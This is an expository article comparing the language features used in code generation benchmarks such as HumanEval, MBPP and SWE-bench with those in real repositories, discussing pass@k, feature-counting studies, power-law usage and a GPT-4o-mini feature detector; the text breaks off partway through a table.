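# Language features in code benchmarks and in real repositories: comparing the two distributions and what a skewed mix does to scores

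## What code benchmarks contain and why the mix of features matters

A code generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks for measuring how well an AI model writes programs. The model writes code for each task, a computer runs the code against tests, and the model's score is the share of tasks whose code passes. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare ways of building models.

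Each programming task needs only some parts of a language. Adding up a list of numbers takes a loop or something equivalent, but not a class, a network connection or an error handler. These constructs and built-in facilities are called *language features*. A benchmark has a mix of them, such as many loops and few classes, and so does real software. If the two mixes differ, a model's benchmark score may be a poor guide to how it would do on real software, but this doesn't always follow, and it is harder to check than it seems.

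### Tasks, tests and pass@k

A benchmark task consists of a prompt, a set of tests and a reference solution. The prompt specifies what the model should write, often by giving a function's name and arguments and a sentence or two of description. The tests call the function with particular inputs and check the outputs. The reference solution is a correct answer that the model doesn't see.

Researchers count the language features in a task's reference solution and treat them as what the task requires, because the prompt is mostly English and contains no loops or classes to count. This measure is imperfect because most tasks have several correct solutions. For example, one programmer may write a loop where another writes a list comprehension (Python's one-line form for building a list), and the tests accept both.

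A model can also give different code each time it gets the same prompt, which makes "did it solve the task?" a question of probability. The usual measure is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated answers passes all of a task's tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the way of computing it that researchers still use. Generate n answers to a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. Then, for that task,

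pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong, and one minus that is the chance that at least one is right. Suppose a model writes ten answers and three pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A tempting shortcut is to take 0.30 as the true success rate and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased; on average it comes out too low.

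The aggregate score is the plain average of the task scores. In a benchmark of 164 tasks, each task counts for about 0.6 of a percentage point, whether it tests something programmers do every hour or once a year. These weights follow from which tasks the makers happened to include, rather than from a deliberate choice.

### HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench

Chen and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released the HumanEval benchmark with that paper. It has 164 Python tasks, each with a function signature, a description, a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote the tasks by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems. The tasks cover language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics, and some resemble easy job interview questions. Codex, the model in the paper, solved 28.8% of the tasks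 with one attempt at each.

Google released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge write 974 short tasks, each with a reference solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. When the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 tasks, allowing more than one label per task, 58% were mathematical, 43% processed lists, 19% processed strings and only 2% centred on other data structures. The instructions partly determined this mix by requiring each solution to be one self-contained function that printed nothing to the console, which ruled out code spread over several files and discouraged much input and output.

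MBPP exists in several versions, so a count of its features should name the one used. The original paper sets aside 500 tasks for testing and also describes a hand-checked set of 426. A later version, MBPP+, keeps 378. *ELF-R* (2026) points out that one recent paper called the 378-task set "MBPP+" and the 500-task set "MBPP". *ELF-R* itself runs the 378 tasks with the original tests rather than the stricter MBPP+ tests.

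*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 real pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. It keeps the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. The model receives the text of the issue and the entire codebase, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and has to produce an edit. The reference solution is the change the project's developers made, which averages 32.8 lines across 1.7 files. The score is the percentage of issues resolved, and the best model in 2023 resolved 1.96%. The tasks are spread unevenly across the projects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists 850 of the 2,294 tasks as coming from Django, a framework for building web sites, so that one project accounts for 37% of the score.

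### A benchmark function beside repository code

The first code sample below follows the style of HumanEval and performs the same task as one of the examples Chen and colleagues give.

```python
def sum_odd_at_even(numbers):
    """Add up the odd numbers at even positions.
    [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12."""
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(numbers):
        if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1:
            total += x
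    return total
```

The second is a simplified file modelled on the part of Django that checks a user's password at login.

```python
from .base import BaseBackend
from .models import User

class PasswordBackend(BaseBackend):
    def authenticate(self, request, name=None, password=None, **extra):
        if name is None:
            name = extra.get("email")
        try:
            user = User.objects.get(name=name)
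        except User.DoesNotExist:
            return None
        if user.check_password(password):
            return user
```

They are about the same length, and neither is difficult for a working programmer. The features are another matter.

| Language feature | Benchmark-style function | Repository-style file |
|---|---|---|
| Function or method, assignment, condition | yes | yes |
| Loop | yes | no |
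| Arithmetic | yes | no |
| Import from another file | no | yes |
| Class with inheritance | no | yes |
| Default and open-ended keyword arguments | no | yes |
| Exception handling (try/except) | no | yes |
| Database lookup | no | yes |

The second file also can't run alone. It depends on a parent class and a user model defined elsewhere, and writing it correctly requires knowing how those behave.

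These two examples were picked for contrast, so they don't show how common any feature is. Repositories contain plenty of plain loops, and some HumanEval tasks use slicing, comprehensions and string methods. The real Django method is the subject of a SWE-bench task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the reference solution, which adds two lines, a condition and a return. The fix contains none of the exception handling or database lookup in the method around it.

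### Does the mix match, and does it matter?

A researcher can check whether a benchmark's mix of language features matches that of real code by counting the features in each and comparing the proportions, without running any AI model. Counting alone can't show whether a mismatch changes the score, because that depends on the models being tested.

The mix of features in a benchmark affects a model's score only to the extent that the model does better on some kinds of task than on others. A model that passes 80% of tasks built around loops and 80% of tasks built around exception handling scores 80% on any mix of the two. A model that passes 90% of the loop tasks and 50% of the exception-handling tasks scores 88% on a benchmark with 95% loop tasks and 74% on one with 60% loop tasks. If a model is weaker on the over-represented kind of task, the skewed benchmark makes it look worse than it is.

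A benchmark could also have the same mix of features as real code and still be much too easy or too hard, because a task's difficulty doesn't depend only on the features it uses. Chen and colleagues give Codex's pass rates for three sample tasks. It succeeded 90% of the time at adding one to every number in a list, but only 17% of the time at the odd-numbers task above. The reference solutions to both are one-liners that run through a list; the second adds a condition and some arithmetic on positions. On a third task, which undoes a scrambling of the letters in a string, the rate was 0.5%. The difficulty of the last two tasks presumably came more from following the description and getting the logic right than from any unfamiliar Python feature.

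Some indirect evidence suggests that a skewed mix of features affects model rankings less than it affects scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks of all kinds and found that two underlying factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. A model that is strong on one benchmark tends to be strong on the others, so a skewed benchmark might still put models in roughly the right order. But the finding concerns whole benchmarks, not features within one, and it is of little help to someone who wants to know whether a model will get 90% or 60% of their own work right.

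Published claims sometimes confuse which features a benchmark contains with how that mix affects scores. *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units* (Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues, 2026) concludes both that HumanEval and MBPP lack half of the 20 feature categories examined and that the benchmarks overstate what models can do. Showing that features are missing is not enough to support the second conclusion.

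### An older version of the problem

Web developers debated whether benchmarks represent real programs before AI models wrote code. Around 2010, browser makers competed on how fast they ran JavaScript, the language of web pages, and backed their claims with benchmark suites such as SunSpider and V8. *JSMeter* (Ratanaworabhan, Livshits and Simmons, 2010) compared those suites with commercial web sites and found them unrepresentative, because real sites spent their time responding to events and had many short functions and much code that rarely ran. Gouy (2010), in *Real World program behavior*, sent a Ruby mailing list a version of the abstract, which says the suites gave the false impression "that web applications have many loops". Martinsen and Grahn, in *A Comparative Evaluation of the Execution Behavior of JavaScript Benchmarks*, looked at 100 of the most visited sites and found that most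 relied on `eval`, a feature that runs text as code. These studies observed running programs and were concerned with speed, whereas studies of AI benchmarks mostly count features in source code and are concerned with correctness. From 2024 on, researchers raised the same worry about whether AI code benchmarks are representative, and some of them built PythonSaga, a set of Python tasks designed to cover programming concepts more evenly.

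### Where HumanEval and MBPP stand in late 2026

HumanEval no longer separates the best models. The score tracker behind CodeSOTA's *HumanEval* page lists a top score of about 99%, which leaves one or two tasks unsolved, and marks the benchmark as saturated. The leading laboratories now base their headline coding claims on other benchmarks. A June 2026 table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's and OpenAI's release documents includes coding results for SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but not for HumanEval or MBPP. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for flaws, and 80.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

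The replacement benchmarks are also flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory and that many of the tests rejected correct code. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too. A score can therefore be low or high for reasons unrelated to which language features the tasks contain.

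Research on smaller models still uses the two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and their scores still separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (October 2026) tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose pass@1 ranges from 34.1% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 46.0% to 71.2% on MBPP+. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) runs all of HumanEval on ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters to study how groups of AI agents catch one another's mistakes. The "plus" versions are stricter. HumanEval+ adds roughly 764 tests to each task, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). The extra tests catch more wrong answers but don't change the mix of features, because the 164 tasks stay the same.

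That continued use is one reason to keep studying what the two benchmarks contain. They are also easy to study, because their tasks are short and public and each comes with a reference solution. A researcher can check the features of HumanEval by hand, which nobody could do for a real project of 438,000 lines. Saturation also makes the composition more important to anyone reading the score. A model that scores 99% has shown that it can do what is in the benchmark, but if the benchmark has no classes or database code, the score doesn't measure how well the model handles either.

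The same question also applies to a fast-growing number of benchmarks. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and counted 97 new project-level benchmarks in 2025, up from 35 in 2024. Their checklist for benchmark builders includes checking that the tasks cover the abilities and uses the benchmark is supposed to measure.

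## Why real code uses language features unevenly

Programmers use some language features thousands of times as often as others, so a benchmark that matched real code would also use them unevenly. Part of this unevenness would arise in any language, since a program needs more variables than classes. The rest depends on what a project does, who writes it and how old it is. So a small share of classes in a benchmark may be normal, while a complete lack of networking code reflects the benchmark makers' choice of tasks.

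### Grammar and nesting

Nearly every statement in a program names a variable, assigns a value or does arithmetic, as Dyer and Chauhan (2022) observed in *An Exploratory Study on the Predominant Programming Paradigms in Python Code*. Few statements need a generator, which produces its results one at a time.

Even specialised features differ widely in how often they are used. *GitEvo* (Hora, 2026) counts six features of the functional programming style in CPython (the standard implementation of Python), the data analysis library Pandas, and Django. Lambdas, which are small unnamed functions, were the most common with 9,988 uses, followed by 5,552 `yield` statements, 5,130 list comprehensions, 2,454 generator expressions, 657 dictionary comprehensions and 288 set comprehensions. A set comprehension looks almost the same as a list comprehension and is no harder to write, so the difference between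 those two is presumably because programmers need lists more often than sets.

Programs also nest features inside one another. The password-checking file in the previous section has one class, which holds one method, which holds seven statements. A second method of the same length would double the number of statements without adding a class. Classes therefore make up a small share of all feature uses even in fully object-oriented code, and so do try blocks, which enclose the statements they protect. A low share does not mean that classes are unimportant. It is more useful to compare the share of classes in one body of code with the share in another, because nesting lowers both.

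### Eighteen Java features in 31,432 projects

*Mining Billions of AST Nodes to Study Actual and Potential Usage* (Dyer, Rajan and colleagues, 2014), the largest of the older studies, shows how much the unevenness depends on the unit of counting. It covered the Java projects on the hosting site SourceForge that kept their history in CVS or Subversion, two older version control systems. Dropping almost 4,000 projects in which no file could be parsed left 31,432 projects with about 9.1 million Java files. The study searched the latest version of each file, as of September 2013, for 18 features that Java had gained in 2002, 2004 and 2011.

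They counted each feature's total uses and the percentages of files and projects that contain it. Ten of the 18 features appear below.

| Java feature | Added | Uses | Files | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation use (a label attached to code, such as `@Test`) | 2004 | 11,692,911 | 21.98% | 57.07% |
| For-each loop | 2004 | 2,666,411 | 8.40% | 48.61% |
| Variable of a generic type (such as a list of strings) | 2004 | 2,473,581 | 9.24% | 57.15% |
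| `extends` wildcard (a flexible generic type) | 2004 | 411,940 | 1.37% | 15.67% |
| Assertion | 2002 | 408,802 | 1.04% | 12.72% |
| Enum (a type with a fixed list of values) | 2004 | 162,445 | 1.47% | 29.42% |
| Annotation declaration | 2004 | 29,415 | 0.28% | 6.35% |
| Diamond operator (a shorthand for generic types) | 2011 | 22,473 | 0.08% | 0.40% |
| Try-with-resources (closes files automatically) | 2011 | 1,597 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
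| Binary literal (a number written in 0s and 1s) | 2011 | 90 | under 0.01% | 0.02% |

Annotations account for about 60% of the 19.6 million uses of all 18 features. The six features from 2011 together account for 0.14%.

Annotations have 72 times as many uses as enums in the same code, but they appear in only 15 times as many files and not quite twice as many projects. The ratios differ because a count of uses includes every repetition, while a count of projects ignores repetition altogether. A file that has any annotations has nearly six on average. A file with enums has about 1.2, because an enum is a type and Java files tend to define one type each.

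The ranking of features can also change with the unit of counting. The `extends` wildcard has two and a half times as many uses as the enum but appears in about half as many projects. Counting by projects even puts generic variables slightly ahead of annotations. How uneven real code looks therefore depends on the unit, so anyone comparing a benchmark with real code has to choose one first and apply it to both.

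Code editors such as Eclipse also generate some of the repetition. They typically insert `@Override`, which marks a method as replacing an inherited one and accounted for 47% of annotation uses. Dyer and colleagues still count these uses as adoption because programmers accept and commit them. Without `@Override`, annotations would still rank first with 6.2 million uses, but their lead would be much smaller. The team's *Supplementary Material* (2013) includes the queries and raw counts, so other researchers can recount with different rules.

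### Different projects, different habits

Programmers need different language features for different kinds of program. Peng, Zhang and Hu (2021) built a tool, PyScan, that recognises 22 Python features, and ran it on 35 popular projects from eight application areas, totalling 4.3 million lines of code. Wilson (2021) reviews their study in *Two Papers on Python Language Features*. The five most used features were single inheritance, decorators (which wrap a function to change its behaviour), keyword arguments, for loops and nested classes, but usage differed between areas. For example, projects in DevOps (tools for deploying and running software) often used exception handling. This is plausible, since such programs contact servers and run commands that may fail.

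Wilson, who has written a lot of Python, was surprised to find nested classes so high on the list. He wondered whether his style was unusual or nested classes were more common in areas he didn't work in. His surprise is a good argument for counting how often features are used, since even an experienced programmer has seen only some kinds of code.

With 35 projects in eight areas, each area has only four or five, so a single project can skew the results. In *Quantifying the Transition from Python 2 to 3*, a study of 51 Python applications, Malloy and Power (2017) counted 591 uses of a form of the `with` statement that opens several resources at once. Of these, 471 were in Neutron, the networking part of the OpenStack cloud software, in just 64 of its 1,411 files.

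Neutron's use of the feature may reflect its programmers' habits as much as the subject of their code, networking. Five other OpenStack projects in the same collection (Cinder, Heat, Magnum, Manila and Nova) had two uses in total, while Django had 53. Dyer and colleagues found something similar in Java. Among projects with at least six committers (people who submit code), 1,121 used annotations, and in almost 900 of those, three people accounted for roughly 90% or more of the uses.

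Removing Neutron from the 51 applications would cut the count for this kind of `with` statement by 80%. Anyone building a reference corpus from a few dozen projects should therefore check whether one project supplies most of a feature's uses.

Larger samples reduce this risk. *Complex Python Features in the Wild* (Yang, Milanova and Hirzel, 2022) examined over 3 million Python files from GitHub. It found that decorators and context managers, the objects that `with` statements rely on, were surprisingly widespread, while dynamic features, such as running text as code, were infrequent. The result for decorators agrees with that of Peng and colleagues, who used a very different sample.

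### New features spread slowly

Java gained try-with-resources in July 2011. The feature automatically closes a file or network connection, even if an error interrupts the program. Programmers previously had to arrange this by hand. About two years later, Dyer and colleagues found 1,597 uses in roughly 66 projects.

The age of the code explains some of this. Most of the files already existed when the feature came out, and only about 3,000 of the projects had been active since. But the 66 projects that used it are still only about 2% of those 3,000. The researchers also counted missed opportunities, which they defined as try statements that closed a resource by hand in the `finally` block. Files created after the release contained about 33,000 of these, about 20 times the number of actual uses. For the diamond operator, which only saves typing, they found 414,000 missed opportunities in new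 files against 22,473 uses.

Real code uses language features unevenly partly because programmers don't know about some features or don't think of them. *Making Python Code Idiomatic by Automatic Refactoring Non-Idiomatic Python Code* (2022) examined 7,638 Python projects and found widespread code that could have used Python's shorthand forms but didn't. Many files contained both styles. Questions on Stack Overflow suggested that developers often hadn't heard of these forms or weren't sure when to use them.

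Projects also avoid newer features to stay compatible with older versions of a language. Python 3.0 came out in December 2008 and couldn't run many Python 2 programs without changes. To see which applications had moved to Python 3, Malloy and Power built PyComply, a tool with a separate parser for each major version of Python, and measured what percentage of each application's files each parser accepted. In March 2017, more than eight years after the release, 49 of the 51 applications still used only Python 2.7 syntax. Of these, 31 also parsed as Python 3 and 18 did not. Only Django and IPython had begun to use syntax that ruled out Python 2.

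Malloy and Power then tested two other explanations, that the projects were inactive and that their programmers disliked change, and found evidence against both. Three-quarters of the projects had made at least 66% of their commits since Python 3.0 came out, and the projects had taken up new versions of Python 2 within two or three years. When Python's developers added four Python 3 features to Python 2.7, 35 of the 51 applications used at least one of them. Programmers most likely avoided the other new features because using them would have shut out anyone still running Python 2.

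Official support for Python 2 ended in 2020, so these figures no longer describe Python as people write it. But any library that supports older versions of its language has the same reason to avoid new features. The date of a reference corpus matters because old code makes a new feature look rarer than it is in code people write today.

AI-written code might slow adoption further. The blog post *Discussing new language features is more fun than measuring feature usage* argues that if developers get most of their new code from language models, new features are unlikely ever to catch on, because the models' training data will contain too few examples. The post has no measurements to support this, and a model with access to a language's current documentation doesn't depend only on its training data.

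### The long tail of library calls

A language has a few dozen constructs, while its libraries offer many thousands of classes and functions. Library use is even more concentrated than the use of language constructs. *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients* (Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues, 2019) studied the 94 most popular libraries on Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, and recorded which of their public types (classes, interfaces and annotations) other programs used.

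In an extreme case, 94.2% of the 21,398 programs that use the logging library slf4j-api need only two of its more than 30 public types. Other libraries show the same pattern less strongly. For half of the libraries studied, one could hide at least 88% of the types in use and leave more than three-quarters of the programs unaffected.

Yet almost every feature has some users. Harrand and colleagues found that across all versions of the libraries, many of which had few users, the median library had 71.8% of its types unused. For the most popular version of each library, the median was 2.6%. Some features that appear unused in a small sample are therefore used by code outside it.

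The same study also suggests that the libraries a project lists can overstate which ones it uses. In 41% of cases, a program declared a dependency on a library that its compiled code never referred to. Some of these declarations had a purpose, such as making a library available to another one, but others were probably left over or copied from elsewhere.

### Zipf's law and the straight line

Qiu, Li and Leung, in *Understanding the API Usage in Java*, studied 5,185 Java projects and concluded that library use follows a Zipf distribution. To see what this means, sort the items from most to least used, so that the most common has rank 1. Under a power law, the number of uses f at rank r is

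f(r) = C / r^a

where C and a are constants. Zipf's law is the case in which a is about 1. The second item then has half as many uses as the first, the tenth has a tenth as many, and rank times uses stays roughly constant.

Dyer and colleagues' lists of the ten most common generic types and the ten most common annotations are a convenient test. These are five of the ten ranks, with uses in millions.

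| Rank | Generic type | Uses | Rank × uses | Annotation | Uses | Rank × uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `List` | 3.63 | 3.6 | `@Override` | 5.53 | 5.5 |
| 2 | `ArrayList` | 2.15 | 4.3 | `@Test` | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 3 | `Map` | 1.16 | 3.5 | `@SuppressWarnings` | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| 5 | `Set` | 0.81 | 4.1 | `@XmlElement` | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 10 | `HashSet` | 0.38 | 3.8 | `@Deprecated` | 0.08 | 0.8 |

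(The generic types add up to more than the 2.5 million generic variables in the earlier table, so the two queries must have counted differently. Only the relative sizes matter here.)

The generic types fit Zipf's law well, since rank multiplied by number of uses stays between 3.4 and 4.5 million for all ten. The annotations don't fit it well because their uses fall much faster with rank, and `@Override` is far ahead of the rest.

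The usual way to check for a power law is to plot the data with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log f = log C − a log r, which is a straight line with slope −a. For the ten generic types, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.95 and accounts for 98% of the variation. For the annotations, the slope is −1.84 and the line accounts for 97%.

A good fit of this kind is weak evidence for a power law, because many other patterns produce one. Suppose each item has 20% fewer uses than the one before (1,000, 800, 640 and so on). This decline is exponential, not a power law, yet over ten ranks a straight line on the log-log plot accounts for 91% of the variation. Sorting the items guarantees that the points slope downward, and logarithmic scales flatten much of the curvature. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve,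 is even harder to distinguish from a power law by eye. A proper test needs data over a much wider range than ten ranks and must compare how well the power law and the alternatives fit the same counts.

When comparing a benchmark with real code, the length of the tail matters more than the exact formula. In a library with 1,000 methods whose use follows Zipf's law exactly, the most popular method gets about 13% of the calls and the 500th gets 0.027%. A benchmark with 500 calls to this library, drawn at random from real code, would have an 87% chance of missing the 500th method, and most of the less popular half would be absent. A missing item is therefore evidence of a skewed benchmark only if it's common enough that a fair sample of that size should have included it.

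### Rare features can still matter

How often programmers use a feature doesn't show how hard it is to use correctly, how much damage a mistake would do, or whether they should use it at all. Qiu and colleagues found that deprecated parts of Java's libraries were still widely used, in some cases long after they were deprecated. Exception handling is also common, but *Breaking Type Safety in Go* (2020) cites an earlier study of Java and C# that found poor exception-handling practices in every project it examined.

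Rare features can cause disproportionate trouble. The dynamic features that Yang and colleagues found to be infrequent are also the ones that make a program hard to analyse automatically, because its behaviour is difficult to determine before it runs.

Java's try-with-resources is the clearest example of a feature that is rare even though much code could use it. It closes files and connections automatically, even after an error. Dyer and colleagues searched for methods that closed them by hand in a way that an error could skip, leaving them open, and found 193,768 possible cases. Half of the 30 they checked at random were real bugs, which suggests that there were tens of thousands in all. Try-with-resources made up only about one in 12,000 of the feature uses they counted, and it would be as rare in a benchmark with the same proportions.

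## Counting language features in tasks and repositories

To compare a benchmark with real code, a researcher needs a list of features, a tool that finds them, a collection of repositories and a unit of counting. Each choice can change the result. Researchers usually compare the *feature share*, which is the number of uses of one feature divided by the number of uses of all counted features in the same body of code. Because the shares add up to 100%, adding a common feature to the list lowers the share of every other feature.

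### The list of features

The simplest list of features comes from the language's own grammar. Before Python runs a program, it turns the text into a *syntax tree*, in which every loop, call, name and number is a node of a particular type. The `ast` module in Python's standard library gives access to this tree, so a short script can count the nodes of each type in any number of files. The blog post *What Features of Python Do I Use?* includes such a script and its results for a textbook's example programs, whose 248 files contain 173 `for` loops, 150 class definitions and 18 `try` statements.

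Most node types aren't what a programmer would call a language feature. The two most common in the textbook code, `Load` (reading a value) and `Name` (the name of a variable or function), together make up nearly half of the roughly 43,800 nodes. `for` loops make up 0.4% of all nodes, but 1.0% of those left after removing `Load`, `Name` and the similar types `Store` and `Constant`. Some familiar features have no node type of their own, so the script has to look for them separately. Python stores an `else` as part of the `if` node, and a decorator as an ordinary name or call attached to a function.

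A hand-made list can include whatever its makers consider a feature. In *pycefr*, Robles, Kula and colleagues (2021) listed over 100 elements from several Python textbooks, including some combinations of nodes, such as a list inside a list. They also sorted them into six levels of difficulty, from A1 to C2, like those for learners of foreign languages. Levels would let a researcher check whether a benchmark has too few advanced features in general, but they are a matter of judgement. Robles and colleagues put the test `if __name__ == "__main__"`, which checks whether someone has run a file directly, at level B2 because textbooks explain it late. After teaching a course, they decided it probably belonged lower.

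Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used broader categories called *knowledge units* (KUs). A KU is a set of related capabilities, which are things programmers can do with a language's constructs and libraries. Exception Handling, for example, has four capabilities: catching errors with `try` and `except`, raising an exception, handling several kinds of exception, and cleaning up in a `finally` block.

KUs can cover features with no syntax of their own. A network request in Python is just a function call, so a count of node types would not distinguish it from other calls, but the KU list has a Networking category. Broad categories also suit small benchmarks, where most of 100 separate features would appear only a few times or not at all.

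### How GPT-4o-mini produced the 20 KUs

In earlier work on Java, the researchers took their KUs from certification exam topics. For Python, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. They explained the idea of a KU in the prompt, gave Loop as an example and asked for all the others. They then asked for more, up to five times, until the model began to repeat itself. Two of the researchers reviewed the answers and removed KUs about outside libraries, such as pandas, which left twenty.

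| Kind | Knowledge units |
|---|---|
| Basic operations | Variable, Operators, Condition, Loop, Function, Data Structure, String Manipulation |
| Special forms of functions and loops | Anonymous Function (lambda), Comprehension, Generators, Closures (functions that remember values from the function around them), Decorators |
| Program structure and safety | Object-Oriented Programming, Exception Handling, Context Managers |
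| Work with files, networks and data | File Handling, Concurrency (running several tasks at once), Networking, Serialization (converting data to a format such as JSON), Database |

The researchers didn't apply their rule about outside libraries consistently. The Networking KU mentions `requests` and the Database KU mentions SQLAlchemy, and neither library comes with Python.

As a check, they compared the list with the topics of four exams from the Python Institute, which certifies programmers. They concluded that the KUs fully covered the core and advanced concepts in the exams. They said the model had also listed generators, closures and decorators, which the exams did not explicitly include.

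The exam descriptions contradict both statements. The Python Institute's *PCPP1™* (2022) syllabus, for a professional-level exam, lists closures and decorators. According to a course listing from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the associate-level exam, PCAP, covers generators and closures. No KU covers importing code or organising it into modules, although "Modules and Packages" made up 12% of the older version of PCAP, according to Edube's *PCAP™* page. Nor does any KU cover graphical interfaces, the subject of 8 of the 45 questions on the PCPP1 exam.

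None of the 20 KUs covers imports. This is a real problem because how much a file imports from elsewhere in its project is one of the clearest differences between repository files and self-contained benchmark functions. The list will also need updating as the language and its users change. The Python Institute's *PCAP™* (2026) syllabus, revised in November, includes Python's `match` statement, which chooses between patterns and isn't among any KU's capabilities.

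### Code that fits two categories

The KUs also overlap. In the statement `x = 1`, assigning a variable and using a number are both capabilities of the Variable KU, and using the assignment operator `=` is a capability of the Operators KU, so anyone following the list literally would count three uses. The label `@staticmethod`, which marks a method that doesn't need an object, belongs to both Decorators and Object-Oriented Programming. Opening a file in a `with` statement fits both File Handling and Context Managers. The prompt for the researchers' detector has no rule for choosing between two matching KUs.

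If the same double counting happens in the benchmark and in the repositories, it doesn't directly favour either one, but it gives extra weight to assignments and so lowers the share of everything else in code with many assignments. Variable and Operators together account for about half of all KU uses in the real projects, and part of that half may be the same equals signs counted twice. Deciding in advance which single KU each construct belongs to avoids the problem.

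Dyer and Chauhan faced a similar problem when they sorted Python code by programming style. A single statement can be both object-oriented and functional, for instance if it calls a method and passes it a lambda. They let a statement count towards several styles, but at most once towards each. Under this rule, their script counted a nine-line statement in one file as one object-oriented use, although every line had a method call. They suspect that the people who classified the same file by eye counted several.

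### Parser or language model

A parser is a program that builds a syntax tree. It gives an exact, repeatable count of any feature that has its own node type, and it runs quickly with very little compute.

A syntax tree doesn't show what the values in a program are. The call in `client.get(url)` might send a network request or look something up in a dictionary, and the plus sign in `a + b` might add numbers or join strings. Dyer and Chauhan couldn't always tell whether a call such as `thing.run()` used an object's method or a function from an imported file. They tracked each file's imports to help decide, but some cases remained ambiguous even to people.

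More elaborate tools resolve part of this. *LUPA* (Vlasova, Tigina and colleagues, 2022) presents a counter built on the software that powers JetBrains' code editors. The counter can follow a name to its definition in another file and work out that the condition in `while 2+2 != 4` is never true. The extra analysis is slow. It took an average of 6.5 seconds per project on a laptop, or about 19 hours for the 10,442 projects in their study of the programming language Kotlin.

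That study also shows why the code around a feature can matter. Kotlin has two common ways to write a range of numbers, `X..Y` and `X until Y`, which made up 52.2% and 45.6% of uses overall. But `X..Y` was more than three times as common as `X until Y` in `if` conditions, while `X until Y` was twice as common in `for` loops. A benchmark could match the overall shares and still differ from real code in where it uses each form.

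Parsers also fail on some files. *SWHForest* (2026), a collection of 52 million parsed source files, found syntax errors in 1.4% of Python files and 12.1% of C files. The errors in C came mainly from macros, abbreviations that a separate program expands before compiling. Python's own parser rejects a whole file over a single error. A count with Python 3 therefore leaves out files that still use Python 2 syntax, which makes the projects look newer than they are.

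Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues instead used a language model, again GPT-4o-mini. They gave it each file without its comments, the list of KUs and their capabilities, and two worked examples. The model returned a count for each KU, which was meant to be the sum of the counts for its capabilities. For example, a file that creates one thread, defines two asynchronous functions and runs one task through the `concurrent.futures` module should get 4 for Concurrency.

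With this method, nobody has to write a rule for each feature, and the model can use context. For example, it can often tell from the surrounding code that `client.get(url)` is a network request. But it may miscount, especially in a long file with hundreds of operators. Its answers can also vary between runs, and if OpenAI withdraws that version of the model, nobody will be able to repeat the count exactly.

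### What 93% accuracy means

To test the detector, two of the researchers labelled the KUs in HumanEval's reference solutions and in 200 randomly chosen files from real projects. They reported 93% accuracy. It is unclear from the paper whether the detector had to count each KU correctly or only identify which KUs were present. If it reports 30 operators in a file that has 40, it is right about presence but wrong about the count, and feature shares depend on the counts.

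A single figure also can't show how well the detector finds rare KUs. If a KU appears in 2% of files, a detector that never reports it is still right for 98% of files. It would help to know, for each KU, what share of the real uses the detector found and what share of its reported uses were real.

The two researchers worked together and settled doubtful cases by discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently. In Dyer and Chauhan's study, three people separately classified 102 Python files by programming style. Their agreement was 0.717 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.909 after they discussed their differences. The script's classifications matched the human ones on 82% of the files. KUs are more specific than programming styles, so people may agree on them more easily, but the overlaps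 suggest that they wouldn't always agree.

Researchers can use a parser to count constructs such as loops and `try` statements, and a language model to count categories that depend on meaning, such as networking. They can also run both on loops, where the parser's count is reliable, to see how often the model miscounts.

### One function counted both ways

The following function reads lines such as `Ana,12` into a dictionary of scores and reports how many lines it couldn't read.

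```python
def read_scores(lines):
    scores = {}
    bad = 0
    for line in lines:
        try:
            name, points = line.split(",")
            scores[name] = int(points)
        except ValueError:
            bad += 1
    return scores, "%d bad" % bad
```

Its syntax tree has 61 nodes, including one function definition, one `for` loop, one `try` statement with one `except`, four assignments and two calls. Another 34 are names or markers for reading and writing values. The percent sign in the last line inserts a number into a string, but its node type is `Mod`, the same as for the remainder in `7 % 2`.

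The next table shows hand counts for the same function, using the KU list. Where the list is ambiguous, the table gives the lowest and highest reasonable counts.

| Knowledge unit | What matches | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | `=` four times, `+=` once | 5 |
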